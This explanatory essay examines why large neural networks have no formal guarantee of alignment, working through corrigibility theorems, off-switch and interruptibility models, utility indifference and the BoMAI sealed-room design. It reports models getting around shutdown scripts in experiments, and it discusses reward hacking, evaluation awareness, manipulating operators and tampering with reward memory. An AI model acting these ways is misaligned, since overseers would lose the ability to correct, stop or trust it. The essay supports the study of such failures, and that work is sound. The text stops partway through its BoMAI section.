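# Why large neural networks have no formal guarantee of alignment, and the use of sandboxing, restricted control and myopic objectives instead

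## What a guarantee of alignment would have to say

AI alignment means that a system behaves as its developers and users intend, including in situations nobody tested. A formal guarantee of alignment would be a proof, from stated premises, that a particular system has this property. Nobody has such a proof for the large neural networks behind today's chatbots and coding assistants. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (Ngo, Chan and Mindermann, 2022) argues that people cannot formally verify that these networks will behave as intended because the networks are effectively black boxes. *Beyond the Black Box* (2026), a survey of the theory of language models, lists as an open question whether mathematics can guarantee that a model will not behave harmfully.

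Developers have continued their work without a guarantee of alignment. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, explained in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) that it cannot yet fully rely on alignment to prevent harm. During research it therefore relies heavily on security and on sandboxing, which means running a system in an isolated computing environment that limits what it can access.

### How a neural network gets its behaviour

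A neural network is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable settings, called weights. It takes in numbers that represent text, images or sound, passes them through layers of simple units called neurons, and outputs more numbers. Each neuron multiplies its inputs by weights, adds up the products and passes on a transformed total. How the network handles passwords, for example, depends on all its weights acting together rather than on a line such as "keep passwords private" written by a programmer.

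Programmers write the procedure that sets the weights. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment by more than 100 independent experts, developers begin with pre-training, in which the network processes billions or trillions of examples and an algorithm adjusts the weights when the network makes mistakes. For a language model, the task is usually to predict the next piece of text. Pre-training takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. The resulting network can continue almost any kind of text, helpful or not.

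Developers then refine the network, in part by reinforcement learning. Here the network serves as a *policy*, a rule that maps what a system has seen to what it does next. The policy acts, a scoring procedure returns a number (the *reward*), and the algorithm changes the weights so that actions with high reward become more likely. The score may come from a second model that imitates human ratings, or from an automatic check, such as whether a piece of code passes its tests. Training usually adds reward up over a bounded stretch of interaction, or *episode*. If *r*ₜ is the reward at step *t*, a simple objective for the action at that step is

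*r*ₜ + *r*ₜ₊₁ + … + *r*ₜ₊ₕ₋₁

where *h* is the *horizon*, the number of steps whose consequences count. With *h* = 1 only the immediate reward matters.

This procedure increases a numerical reward but never checks that the finished policy has a given property. A policy can earn a high reward without doing what the designers wanted, a failure known as reward hacking.

Much of the concern about alignment is now about agents. An agent is a network whose outputs other software carries out as actions, using tools such as a web browser, a file system or a command line.

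### One agent, two requirements

A company might use a coding agent on a software project to read and edit files, run tests and download the libraries it needs. The company sets one firm rule, that the agent must never send data outside the project. The rule addresses a real concern. IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, a Chinese news report on OpenAI's safety practices, lists data leaks and sending sensitive information to unauthorised destinations among the things OpenAI guards against when its own staff use its models.

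The company can state this rule exactly. Let *S* be the list of approved destinations. The rule holds if every outgoing transfer, at every moment, goes to a destination in *S*. A short program can check this by comparing addresses, without any information about why the agent made the transfer. "Outgoing transfer" needs a careful definition, because looking up a web address can carry data out, and so can leaving a file where another program will collect it. Engineers can force every external effect through one software interface, the *action boundary*, and state the rule in terms of that interface.

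The rule could instead be "does what its users intend". A user might ask the agent to make the failing tests pass, and the agent might delete one of them. The deletion may be what the user wanted if the test was obsolete, but it defeats the purpose of the request if the test was catching a real bug. The file operation is identical in both cases, so inspecting it can't distinguish them. Checking the rule would require knowing what the user had in mind, and perhaps what the user would have answered if asked.

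Großmann (2026) notes in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* that an intention can be an explicit instruction, a broader goal, an expected consequence or an outcome that the user would have endorsed. Unless someone fixes the meaning beforehand, people can call almost any bad result "unintended" afterwards. Großmann argues against treating alignment as a solvable problem, but he grants that developers can explicitly specify narrow targets, such as restricting an agent to approved actions.

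### The five parts of a guarantee

A complete guarantee has this form:

*Given premises A: for every input x in D and every time t up to T, property P holds of network f.*

A guarantee of alignment would have to specify a system (*f*), a property (*P*), the inputs covered (*D*), the length of time covered (*T*) and the premises (*A*). *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposes a closely related scheme for building AI systems with quantitative safety guarantees. The scheme needs a specification, which corresponds to *P*; a mathematical model of the environment, which makes up much of *A*; and a verifier, which produces the proof or the bound.

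**The system.** The weights completely specify *f*, so anyone who has them can compute what the network does with a given input, but people lack a description of *f* compact enough to reason with. A product also includes more than its network. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes ChatGPT as several models joined to a chat interface, content processing and web access. Developers also often keep adjusting a system after release, and a proof about one set of weights does not apply to the next. The data rule largely avoids these problems, because a boundary that blocks every unapproved transfer does so whatever network is behind it. Dalrymple and colleagues likewise say their scheme can yield a guarantee even when the AI system remains uninterpretable.

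There is no agreed statement of the property *P* that a proof of alignment would establish. Großmann repeats a distinction by the philosopher Iason Gabriel between instructions, intentions, preferences, interests and values. Any of these could be the target, and a proof about one would not carry over to the others. Narrower properties are also hard to state. Dalrymple and colleagues consider the requirement that a chatbot never give harmful advice. Whether advice does harm depends on many facts about the world outside the conversation, so the property concerns outcomes as well as outputs. One could require instead that the chatbot never give advice it "believes" to be harmful, but then the verifier needs a reliable way to extract beliefs from a black-box network. Replacing harm with a measurable proxy leads to the same problem as with reward, because a proxy that tracks harm well in ordinary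 use may stop tracking it once a capable system optimises against it.

A language model reads text as a string of tokens, which are words or fragments of words. With 100,000 possible tokens and an input of 1,000 tokens, there are 10⁵⁰⁰⁰ possible inputs. A proof does not have to try them all, just as a proof in algebra does not have to try every number, but it does need some regularity in *f* that it can use. The definition of alignment makes the set of inputs *D* even larger, because it includes situations that nobody foresaw. Ngo and colleagues describe a small experiment in which agents earned reward for opening boxes and needed one key for each box. The policy did well in training, where there were more boxes than keys. The test used a different *D*, with more keys than boxes, and the policy kept skilfully collecting keys, most of which it could no longer use.

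The longer a guarantee has to last, the more accurate its premises must be. Dalrymple and colleagues consider a policy that provably satisfies its specification for *n* steps relative to a model of the environment. If the model is wrong with probability at most *ε* at each step, the policy satisfies the specification in the real world with probability at least (1 − *ε*)ⁿ. When *ε* is one in a thousand, this lower bound is about 90 per cent over 100 steps and 37 per cent over 1,000. The true probability may be much higher, but the proof doesn't guarantee it.

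Long tasks also expose a system to more situations. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that the persistence of long-running models gives them more opportunities to take unwanted actions. The company had paused internal access to one such model after seeing failures that its existing pre-deployment evaluations had not captured. For the coding agent, *T* can be the life of the project. Alignment has no such end point, because consequences continue after the agent stops. Großmann imagines an AI system that invented the Transformer, the network design behind current language models, in 2000. People at the time might reasonably have judged the act aligned. If Transformers later contributed to severe harm, a test based on eventual consequences would judge it misaligned.

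The guarantee for the coding agent depends on the boundary software working correctly, the operating system offering no way around it, and the list *S* being right. If someone adds a public file-sharing site to *S*, the agent can publish the whole project without breaking the rule. These assumptions are demanding, but an engineer can list them and test them one at a time.

A guarantee of alignment would need premises about how people and institutions respond to what the system does. Großmann regards a sufficiently accurate account of these responses as a strong assumption in an open and changing environment. Dalrymple and colleagues reply that a model of the environment can include its own uncertainty, and that every safety strategy depends on beliefs about the world, which a formal model at least makes explicit. They add that an AI system able to carry out complicated plans reliably enough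 to endanger humanity would itself be evidence that accurate models are possible. This last reply is weaker than it looks, because accurate predictions inside a trained network would not give human auditors a model they could inspect, and Dalrymple and colleagues concede that a model of human behaviour may have to trade accuracy against interpretability.

### Proof, statistical bound and accumulated evidence

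Assurance comes in different strengths, and "guarantee" properly belongs only to some of them.

A deductive proof covers every case in *D*, so if its premises are true, no counterexample exists and further testing adds nothing. The conclusion may be a probability. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) counts as "guaranteed" both systems that are sure to meet their specification and those that meet it with a guaranteed probability.

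A statistical bound comes from a sample. Suppose the company runs its coding agent *n* times and sees no leak. If the true chance of a leak in each run were *p*, the probability of seeing none would be (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5 per cent gives *p* ≈ 3/*n*. After 10,000 clean runs, the company can therefore state with 95 per cent confidence that the leak rate is at most about 3 in 10,000. At a million runs a day, that bound allows about 300 leaks a day, which is why Großmann doubts that rare failures are good enough at scale. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest that a million miles of safe autonomous driving shows the failure rate is "probably" below one in a million miles. By the same formula, the confidence in that claim is 63 per cent, and the bound at 95 per cent confidence is three in a million miles.

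The calculation assumes that the test runs are independent, that they resemble real use and that somebody would notice a failure. A model that recognises when it is being tested, which is called evaluation awareness, may behave differently in tests than in real use. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* found that it has become more common for models to distinguish test settings from deployment. A statistical bound on alignment failures also needs a definite *P*, like a proof, because nobody can count failures without knowing what a failure is.

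The remaining kind of support is evidence that sets no bound on the risk, such as benchmark scores, attempts by hired testers to provoke bad behaviour, studies of a network's internals, and months of use without an incident. Developers may organise this evidence into a safety case, a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. A single failure can refute a claim of safety, but the remaining risk is still unknown after a run of successes. Dalrymple and colleagues recall that testers evaluated ChatGPT in detail over several months, yet users got around its precautions within a day of its release. They add that, in the extreme case, someone could plant a hidden trigger in a network, and detecting it without already knowing the trigger would be cryptographically hard.

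Their argument for quantifying risk draws on civil engineering. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, and a better theory of structures later cut the failure rate to below 0.4 per cent per decade. The comparison is a fair one, but bridge builders already knew what counted as a collapse, and it is less clear what counts as a failure of alignment.

### Limits on reach, action and reward

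None of the following measures proves alignment. Each replaces it with a narrower question that people have a better chance of answering.

Sandboxing limits what a system can reach. If the coding agent runs on a machine with no route to the internet, it cannot send the project's files there, however it was trained. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026), OpenAI uses alignment to make harmful or unauthorised actions less likely, and security measures to limit what its systems can access or affect. These limits have to hold even when an agent tries to get past them, and EdexLive's *Rogue AI threat* reports that OpenAI now requires this.

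Restricted control limits what a system may do with the things it can reach. The coding agent might be allowed to edit files but need a person's approval before it releases software to customers, and it might have no password for the payment system. These limits govern individual actions, but they do not guarantee that the code the agent is allowed to write is what its users wanted.

A myopic objective changes training to count only the reward of the current step or episode, which in the formula above means a small *h* or a sum that stops when the episode ends. If training scores each of the coding agent's edits separately, saving a copy of a password for use next month adds nothing to the score, because the sum excludes next month's reward. Sandboxing and restricted control are widely used, but the case for myopic objectives so far rests on theory and experiments. A short horizon also doesn't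 remove incentives for immediate harm. If leaking a file would raise the current edit's score, a myopic objective rewards the leak.

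## Theorems about idealised agents and the premises they need

An agent is *corrigible* if it accepts correction from its developers, including shutdown. Researchers have proved that certain idealised agents let people switch them off. Each of these agents has an explicit numerical objective and always takes the action with the highest expected value. Its "beliefs" are probabilities, and its "preferences" are comparisons of expected value. The property *P* in such a theorem is exact but narrow, and whether the theorem applies to a real system depends mostly on whether the system satisfies the premises *A*.

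### The off-switch game

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) analyses a game between a human and a robot. The robot is considering an action worth some amount *U* to the human. The human knows *U*, while the robot has only a probability distribution over it. The robot's goal is to maximise value for the human. It can act at once, bypassing the off switch, or switch itself off, which is worth 0. It can also defer, which means announcing the action and waiting while the human either allows it or switches the robot off.

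Suppose the action is worth +10 or −8 with equal chance. If the robot acts at once, the expected value is ½ × 10 + ½ × (−8) = 1. If it defers to a human who makes no errors, the human allows the action when it is worth +10 and presses the switch when it is worth −8, so the expected value rises to ½ × 10 + ½ × 0 = 5.

The theorem generalises this example. If the human is rational, deferring is never worse than acting or switching off, and it is strictly better whenever the robot gives some probability to both positive and negative values of *U*. A rational human allows the action if *U* is positive and switches the robot off if it is negative, so deferring yields the larger of *U* and 0. The average of that larger number can't be lower than 0 or the average of *U*. In effect, the human tells the robot whether the action is good before the robot takes it.

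Now suppose the human makes the wrong choice with probability *p*, whether the action is good or bad. Deferring is then worth

½ × (1 − *p*) × 10 + ½ × *p* × (−8) = 5 − 9*p*

This equals 1, the value of acting, when *p* = 4/9. Above an error rate of about 44 per cent, the robot does better by bypassing the switch.

Suppose an action is worth +10 if it is good and −8 if it is bad, and the human who decides whether to allow it errs with probability *p*. A robot that is certain the action is good gains nothing by deferring to the human, because acting is worth 10 and deferring is worth 10(1 − *p*). The two are equal if the human never errs, and otherwise deferring is worse. A less certain robot, which gives probability *q* to the action being good, should defer only while *p* is below 8(1 − *q*)/(8 + 2*q*). This limit is about 8 per cent at *q* = 0.9 and less than 1 per cent at *q* = 0.99.

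Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove a similar trade-off for a robot whose belief about *U* follows a normal distribution. Its incentive to defer grows with the variance of that belief and shrinks as the human becomes less reliable. They note that a robot shouldn't always defer. For example, a driverless car taking a toddler to preschool shouldn't give the toddler an off switch. They also point out that designers can't just maximise a robot's uncertainty, because the robot would then be useless.

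*A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) solves the game for arbitrary beliefs and patterns of human error, on the grounds that the original assumptions about them are typically unrealistic. In *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025), the robot has to estimate what the human wants from what the human communicates. If the human is not fully rational, uncertainty is necessary for the robot to leave its off switch alone, but not sufficient, as the 4/9 threshold shows. *On Corrigibility and Alignment in Multi Agent Games* (2025) analyses a version with several agents and obtains corrigibility only in particular cases.

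The result also depends on the premise that the human is the robot's only source of information about *U*. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that a robot with another source might disable the switch, learn about *U* from that source and then decide for itself.

### Safely interruptible agents

The off-switch game involves a single decision, but reinforcement learning agents learn from many. *Safely Interruptible Agents*, by Orseau and Armstrong, considers a warehouse robot that earns more for fetching boxes from outside than for sorting boxes inside. When it rains, a person shuts the robot down and carries it in, and it loses the reward for that trip. The robot may therefore learn to stay inside, although nobody meant to discourage it from fetching boxes. A more capable agent might learn to disable its shutdown button.

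"Safely Interruptible Agents" treats an interruption as a temporary change to the agent's policy instead of an event in its environment. During the interruption, a separate policy, such as "stop moving", chooses the actions. An agent is *safely interruptible* if its own policy still approaches the one that would be best if nobody ever interrupted it again.

Whether an agent has this property depends on its learning algorithm. Q-learning and Sarsa, two standard algorithms, both keep a table *Q*(*s*, *a*) of the estimated value of each action *a* in each state *s*. After an action earns reward *r* and leads to a new state *s*′, each algorithm moves the table entry towards a target:

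- Q-learning: *r* + *γ* × the highest *Q*(*s*′, *a*′) over all actions *a*′
- Sarsa: *r* + *γ* × *Q*(*s*′, *a*′) for the action *a*′ that the agent actually takes next

The discount factor *γ*, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. Q-learning's target uses the value of the best next action, even when an interruption forces the agent to take a different one. If the agent tries every action in every state often enough, its table converges to the correct values for the uninterrupted task, which proves that Q-learning is safely interruptible.

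Sarsa's target includes the forced action, so the algorithm learns lower values for states where people interrupt it. Suppose the discount factor *γ* is ½ and one course of action gives a reward of 0.9 at every step, for a discounted total of 1.8. Another gives 1 at every step, for a total of 2, but leads through a state where an interruption can force an action that gives no reward. If interruptions take effect there at least half the time, the value of the second course falls below 1.75, so Sarsa learns to avoid the interruptions. Orseau and Armstrong fix this by calculating the target from an action that the agent's own policy would have chosen.

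"Safely Interruptible Agents" proves a weaker result for an ideal agent, which no computer could run, that learns to act well in any deterministic environment a computer could simulate. The proof needs interruptions to fail sometimes, because an agent that people always stop in a certain situation never explores what lies beyond it. An interruption takes effect at step *t* with probability 1 − 1/log(*t* + 1). This approaches 1 slowly. With natural logarithms, about one interruption in 14 still fails after a million steps.

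### Utility indifference

Armstrong (2010), in *Utility indifference*, imagines a person ready to destroy an AI system with explosives if it misbehaves. The system would have a reason to take control of the explosives, the detonator or the person. Armstrong proposes removing that reason by making the system indifferent to whether the explosives go off.

*Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2015) studied this idea with a shutdown button. The agent takes an action, sees whether the programmers press the button, and then takes a second action. The programmers have a utility function *U*ₙ, which may contain mistakes, for the agent's normal work, and another, *U*ₛ, that rewards shutting down. They want to combine the two so that the agent shuts down when they press the button, has no incentive to prevent or cause a press, makes any agents it builds obey the button too, and otherwise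 maximises *U*ₙ.

The simplest combination gives the agent *U*ₙ if nobody presses the button and a fixed utility *c* for shutting down if somebody does. Suppose the work is worth 10 and the chance of a press is 50 per cent. With *c* = 0, the agent's expected utility is 5. If it can sacrifice 1 unit of work to cut the chance of a press to 10 per cent, its expected utility rises to 0.9 × 9 = 8.1, so it interferes with the button. With *c* = 20, its expected utility is 15, and sacrificing 1 unit to raise the chance of a press to 90 per cent gives 0.1 × 9 + 0.9 × 20 = 18.9, so it tries to get itself shut down. Soares and colleagues prove that, in general, the first failure occurs when *c* is too low and the second when it is too high.

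Utility indifference adjusts the payment automatically. For each first action *a*, the programmers add to *U*ₛ the correction

*f*(*a*) = E[*U*ₙ | no press, *a*] − E[*U*ₛ | press, *a*]

where E means expected value. After this correction, the agent expects the same amount from a press as from no press, so it will not pay anything to change the chance of one. It still shuts down when somebody presses the button, because *f* depends only on the first action and can't affect the choice of the second.

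This fix creates new problems. Suppose *U*ₙ is 10 if a coin lands heads and 0 if it lands tails. An agent that only watches the coin has an expected utility of 5. If the agent instead builds an arm that presses the button whenever the coin lands tails, the button stays unpressed only when the coin lands heads, so the formula gives this plan a value of 10. The agent therefore builds the arm, which breaks the requirement not to cause a press.

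Utility indifference also gives the agent no reason to make other machines obey the button. If it writes control software for heavy machinery, it won't accept even a tiny loss of *U*ₙ to make the machinery stop on command, because *f* compensates it for whatever goes wrong after a press. Soares and colleagues conclude that no proposal they know of meets all their requirements.

### Newer proofs of corrigibility

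*Corrigibility Transformation* (Hudson, 2025) describes a way to convert almost any goal into one that makes the agent accept updates, including shutdown. The agent is given a way to refuse each update without effort. Its reward for an action is the long-run value that the action would have had under the original goal if the agent had refused updates, plus a small bonus for accepting them. Because refusing takes no effort, the agent gains nothing by working to block updates in some other way, and the bonus makes accepting them the best choice. Hudson proves that the new goal is corrigible, and that it does not reduce performance if a condition on how the agent's goal affects its surroundings holds. But the new goal does not penalise sabotage that takes no effort, so developers have to make sure that disrupting their update channel takes at least a little.

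Hudson's objective is myopic, but its reward includes a prediction of long-run value, so the agent can still carry out long plans. A one-step horizon limits an agent's plans only if the reward leaves out the distant future.

*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (Nayebi, 2025) uses five separate scores instead of one. From highest weight to lowest, they reward waiting for approval, keeping the off switch working, telling the truth, avoiding irreversible effects and doing the task. The main idea of the proof is to set the weights far enough apart that no gain in truthfulness, caution or task value can make up for acting without approval. In a single round, the best policy is always to wait for the human. This holds in the numerical example above even when *p* exceeds 4/9, because Nayebi rewards deference directly instead of deriving it from uncertainty. The drawback is that the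 agent asks permission for everything, so a coding agent built this way would wait for approval before every edit.

Nayebi also covers agents that learn their scores imperfectly, which brings the theory closer to neural networks. The chance of a safety violation is at most proportional to the size of the errors. The abstract describes these as mean-squared errors, but the theorem requires a limit on the largest error over every possible history. A tiny average error doesn't ensure this, because a network can still be badly wrong on a rare input.

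The theorem for repeated interaction is also limited to agents that are nearly myopic. It requires each of three safety margins to exceed 2*B*ₘₐₓ*γ*/(1 − *γ*), where *B*ₘₐₓ is the sum of the four safety weights and the largest weighted task reward. One of these margins can be no larger than the smallest safety weight, while *B*ₘₐₓ is more than four times that weight. The margins can therefore be large enough only if *γ* is below 1/9, which means a reward one step ahead counts for less than a ninth of an immediate one. The theorem's condition for the human to benefit overall is even stricter and can hold only if every safe step has the maximum possible task value and the errors are zero.

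### Premises that fail for a large network

The theorem about interruptions assumes that the designers have written a correct reward function, but developers have only proxies for what users intend. Soares and colleagues allow *U*ₙ to be wrong but still need a correct definition of shutdown in *U*ₛ. They ask what an agent should do if somebody presses the shutdown button while the agent is constructing a building. Dropping control of the machinery could endanger people nearby, while dismantling the site could keep parts of the agent running for days.

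The premise of exact optimisation also fails for trained networks. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (Maier, Maier and David, 2025) divides the gap between a trained model and the ideal one into three errors: training stops before finding the best weights, often deliberately; the data are a finite and often biased sample of real use; and a finite network may be unable to represent the ideal function.

How much these errors matter depends on the theorem. In the off-switch example, deferring beats the next best option by 4, so the agent still defers if it makes a small mistake in valuing the options. Utility indifference has no such margin, so if the correction *f* is too low by 2, the agent will sacrifice up to 1 unit of work to remove a 50 per cent chance of a press.

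The convergence proof for Q-learning requires the agent to try every action in every state infinitely often, but a language model can encounter only a tiny fraction of its possible inputs. The proof also assumes that the agent can get from any state to any other, so no mistake is permanent, but a coding agent that publishes a password can't unpublish it. Orseau and Armstrong leave open whether their result extends to policy-search methods, which adjust a policy directly instead of keeping a table of values. Developers use methods of this kind to refine language models.

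A result that holds only in the limit provides no guarantee at any particular time *T*. The theorem shows only that the ideal agent's average shortfall approaches zero. An agent could satisfy this condition and still behave badly at every square-numbered step (1, 4, 9, 16 and so on) forever, including 1,000 times in its first million steps.

The theorems also require the agent to be clearly separate from its environment. Hudson notes that the result on safe interruptibility applies only if the environment's states exclude the agent and its shutdown signals. A language model with access to a command line may be able to edit the files that control it. Maier and colleagues add that a widely used system changes the world it learns from, as when a recommendation system alters its users' habits.

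*Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad, 2026) reviews experiments by Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues that illustrate how the border breaks down. Schlatter's team gave thirteen models a series of maths problems and warned them partway through that asking for the next problem would run a shutdown script. Three models released in 2025 (o3, GPT-5 and Grok 4) got around the shutdown in 88 to 95 per cent of runs. When the prompt included an instruction to comply, the rate fell to 2 per cent for o3 and 0 per cent for GPT-5, but only to 72 per cent for Grok 4.

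Thorstad doubts that these results show a general resistance to shutdown. The task involved no serious harm, and researchers at Google DeepMind eliminated the behaviour in three leading models by explaining how to comply. This objection concerns why the models acted as they did. It doesn't restore the border, because the models could still access the shutdown script.

### Premises that nobody has established

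Every theorem above describes an agent that maximises a stated objective. Nobody has shown that a trained network represents its reward internally or pursues it. The network may instead have learned a different goal that happened to earn reward in training, a failure known as goal misgeneralisation, or it may have no single goal.

The off-switch game also requires the robot to be uncertain about what the human values and to treat a press of the switch as evidence about those values. *The Veto Variable* (2026) conjectures, without proof, that trained systems usually behave as if their goals were settled, in which case the argument for deference doesn't apply to them. The paper acknowledges a rival view, also unproven, that training which rewards deference could produce stable corrigibility.

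An agent that is unsure how to achieve its goal may still resist correction if the goal itself is wrong. Soares and colleagues imagine an agent that aims to maximise people's inner satisfaction but is unsure how. It would try to learn whether opiates or stimulants work better, but it would still resist anyone who tried to stop it drugging people. The off-switch game avoids this problem by defining the robot's goal from the start as what the human really values.

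Another unproven premise is that the agent's hypotheses include the truth. In the off-switch game, a robot that gives zero probability to the action being harmful will never revise that estimate, however often the human reaches for the switch. The ideal interruptible agent can learn only deterministic, computable environments. For neural networks, Maier and colleagues argue that some approximation error always remains, because the known results guarantee arbitrary accuracy only as networks grow without limit. That makes an exact match unlikely but not impossible, since a particular finite network might represent a particular function perfectly. Nobody can check whether a network matches the ideal function, because that function isn't available for comparison.

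### A property narrower than alignment

Even if all these premises held, the theorems would not prove alignment. Under utility indifference, until the button is pressed, the agent acts exactly like one that maximises *U*ₙ and assumes the button will never be pressed. If *U*ₙ rewards something harmful, the agent does harm until somebody stops it.

Nayebi proves that corrigibility and benefit to the human are logically independent. A policy can obey the shutdown requirements and still do more harm than good on average, and a beneficial policy can violate them. Suppose the coding agent proposes deleting a failing test, and the user approves without noticing that the test had caught a real bug. The agent has deferred correctly, but the result isn't what the user intended.

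### What a design can take from the theorems

These theorems are defensible because they identify what a design has to achieve. Soares and colleagues call their examples toy models and don't expect engineers to attach a shutdown button to a real agent in this way, but their coin example exposes a flaw in an appealing formula before anyone builds a system around it. Orseau and Armstrong trace the problem with Sarsa to one term in its learning rule and show how to change it. The off-switch game gives designers a reason to avoid overconfident estimates of what people want.

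Writing down a proof can also reveal non-mathematical assumptions. *Shutdown Safety Valves for Advanced AI* (2026) considers an AI system whose goal is to shut itself down, using a button placed outside an inner sandbox. If the system becomes capable enough to escape, it presses the button, and its developers learn that they have reached a dangerous level of capability. An informal proof that this prevents disaster assumes that the developers anticipate every dangerous capability when they set up the sandbox, that capabilities grow without sudden jumps, and that the system pursues the right goal correctly. It also assumes that the developers stop building stronger systems after the warning, which no improvement to the sandbox could ensure.

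Pessimistic theorems need the same scrutiny as reassuring ones. The philosopher Elliott Thornley has proved that, under six assumptions, an agent that expects a better outcome if nobody presses its shutdown button will try to prevent a press. One assumption is that the agent cares only about what follows, not about whether it has interfered with the button. Thorstad responds with the example of a dog that would rather keep what it has found in the street but drops it when its owner asks. Some agents like this dog would violate Thornley's assumption. A large network may violate it too, so the theorem doesn't show that the network will resist shutdown.

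Engineers can partly restore some of the failed premises but not others. They can't train a network forever or write down a perfect reward for everything users might intend. They can put the off switch on a separate machine that the agent can't reach, which restores part of the border the proofs assume, and keep backups so that fewer mistakes are permanent. The proposal known as Boxed Myopic Artificial Intelligence goes further by making the border physical, with a sealed room.

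## A theorem that combines a sealed room, a text channel and short episodes

Boxed Myopic Artificial Intelligence, or BoMAI, is a theoretical design for an agent that works in a sealed room, communicates only by text and maximises reward only for the current episode. The room is a sandbox, the text channel restricts what the agent controls, and the limit on reward makes its objective myopic. Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter introduced the design in *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence* (2019) and extended it in *Intelligence and Unambitiousness Using Algorithmic Information Theory* (2021). They prove that, under certain assumptions, the agent eventually earns at least as much reward as a human mentor and has no incentive to change anything outside the room.

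The design responds to a problem with AIXI, Hutter's earlier theoretical agent, which considers every computable hypothesis about the world and chooses the actions with the highest expected reward. Cohen and colleagues argue that AIXI would learn that its reward depends on which key somebody presses on a certain computer. If it took control of that computer and stopped people from interfering, it could give itself the maximum reward for the rest of its existence. This is an example of Stephen Omohundro's instrumental convergence thesis, that agents with very different goals are likely to seek power because power helps with almost any goal.

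BoMAI also builds on the idea of an oracle, an AI system that only answers questions. Stuart Armstrong, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom analysed this idea in 2012. Restricting a system to answers limits its actions, but an oracle that maximised reward over many years could still have an incentive to choose answers for their effect on the people who read them. BoMAI therefore adds a room that delays those effects and an objective that excludes them once the episode is over.

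### The room and the episode

An operator sits in the room with the computer. At each step, the computer displays a text of limited length, and the operator types a reply and a reward between 0 and 1. A cancer researcher might ask for a research proposal and reward the agent according to how promising it looks. If a program can score the task, it can replace the operator. Cohen and colleagues include a person to widen the range of tasks, not as a safety measure.

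The room's only door stays locked during an episode. When the operator presses the button to leave, the computer completes the episode by assigning a reward of 0 to every remaining step, and the door opens only after that. The next episode begins when an operator returns and starts it.

BoMAI chooses its actions only to increase the current episode's reward, and it can't affect the outside world until the operator leaves. By then, the computer has recorded all the rewards for that episode. Changing the outside world therefore can't increase the reward BoMAI is maximising.

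Suppose an honest answer earns a reward of 0.8 in every episode. A manipulative answer earns 0.7 now, but it persuades the operator to do something outside the room that raises the reward to 1.0 in each of the next 100 episodes. Over 101 episodes, manipulation earns 0.7 + 100 × 1.0 = 100.7, while honesty earns 101 × 0.8 = 80.8. An agent that maximises total reward therefore chooses manipulation, but BoMAI chooses the honest answer because it compares only the current episode's rewards, 0.8 and 0.7.

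BoMAI gives later episodes no weight. Merely discounting them wouldn't produce the same result, because manipulation is still the better strategy whenever each episode counts for more than about a third as much as the one before.

### Causal influence diagrams

Cohen and colleagues also present this argument as a causal influence diagram, a type of graph that Tom Everitt and colleagues developed to analyse agents' incentives. The nodes represent the agent's decisions, the rewards it maximises and features of the world. An arrow from one node to another means the first directly affects the second.

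An agent has an *instrumental control incentive* over a feature if it can get more reward by influencing that feature. This requires a path of arrows from one of the agent's decisions, through the feature, to a reward. An ordinary reinforcement learning agent connected to the internet may have such a path through almost any part of the world, including the people who set its reward.

In BoMAI's diagram, the agent's actions affect the state of the room, which affects the current episode's rewards. The room affects the outside world only after the episode ends, so effects through the outside world can reach only the rewards of later episodes. The agent therefore has an instrumental control incentive over the room, which includes the operator, but not over the outside world.

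Cohen and colleagues warn that a favourable diagram alone does not ensure favourable behaviour. The diagram describes how the room really works, but the agent acts on what it has learned about the room, which may be wrong.

### How the agent learns

BoMAI starts with a list of possible *world-models*, each of which predicts the text and reward that the environment will return in response to the agent's actions. Each model has a prior probability, which the agent updates by Bayes' rule, so models that predicted the observed texts and rewards well gain probability and the others lose it. At the start of each episode, the agent selects the most probable model and plans the actions that the model predicts will earn the most reward in that episode.

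In some episodes, a human mentor, who is not the operator, chooses the actions instead of the agent. The agent learns from the mentor's actions and their results. The mentor is a person because, as Michael Cohen explains in *Asymptotically Unambitious AGI* (2019), an online discussion of an early draft, an agent that explored by itself might try killing everyone just to check whether that earned a high reward.

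The probability that the mentor takes over episode *i* is

*p*ᵢ = min{1, *η* × IGᵢ}

where IGᵢ is the information that the agent expects to gain from the mentor's episode and *η* is a positive constant. The agent asks for help more often when it expects to learn more.

The first main theorem is that exploration dies away:

E[*p*₀² + *p*₁² + *p*₂² + …] < ∞

The agent starts with finite uncertainty, so it can gain only a finite amount of information. Each episode's expected gain is at least proportional to *p*ᵢ², so the sum of these squares must also be finite. The mentor may still be needed indefinitely. If *p*ᵢ fell like 1/*i*, for example, the squares would have a finite sum, but the expected number of mentor episodes would keep growing, reaching about 14 after a million episodes.

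The second theorem concerns performance. Let *V*ᵢ(agent) be the reward that BoMAI can expect in episode *i*, and *V*ᵢ(mentor) the reward that the mentor could expect in the same situation. With probability 1,

lim inf [*V*ᵢ(agent) − *V*ᵢ(mentor)] ≥ 0 as *i* → ∞

For any margin, however small, the agent falls short of the mentor by more than that margin only a finite number of times. This follows because the agent's predictions become accurate for both its own plans and the mentor's behaviour. If the mentor's approach were clearly better, the agent would predict this and choose a plan at least as good. Cohen and colleagues expect BoMAI to far exceed human performance, but describe this as speculation.

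### A wrong belief about reward

Accurate predictions are not enough to remove the incentive to tamper. The computer stores each reward in its memory, and somebody could change that memory later. Consider two world-models:

- In the intended model, the reward is the number that the operator enters.
- In the memory-cell model, the reward is whatever number the memory cell eventually holds.

If nobody has ever tampered with the memory, both models predict every past reward equally well. Bayes' rule then leaves their relative probabilities unchanged, however many episodes the agent has completed.

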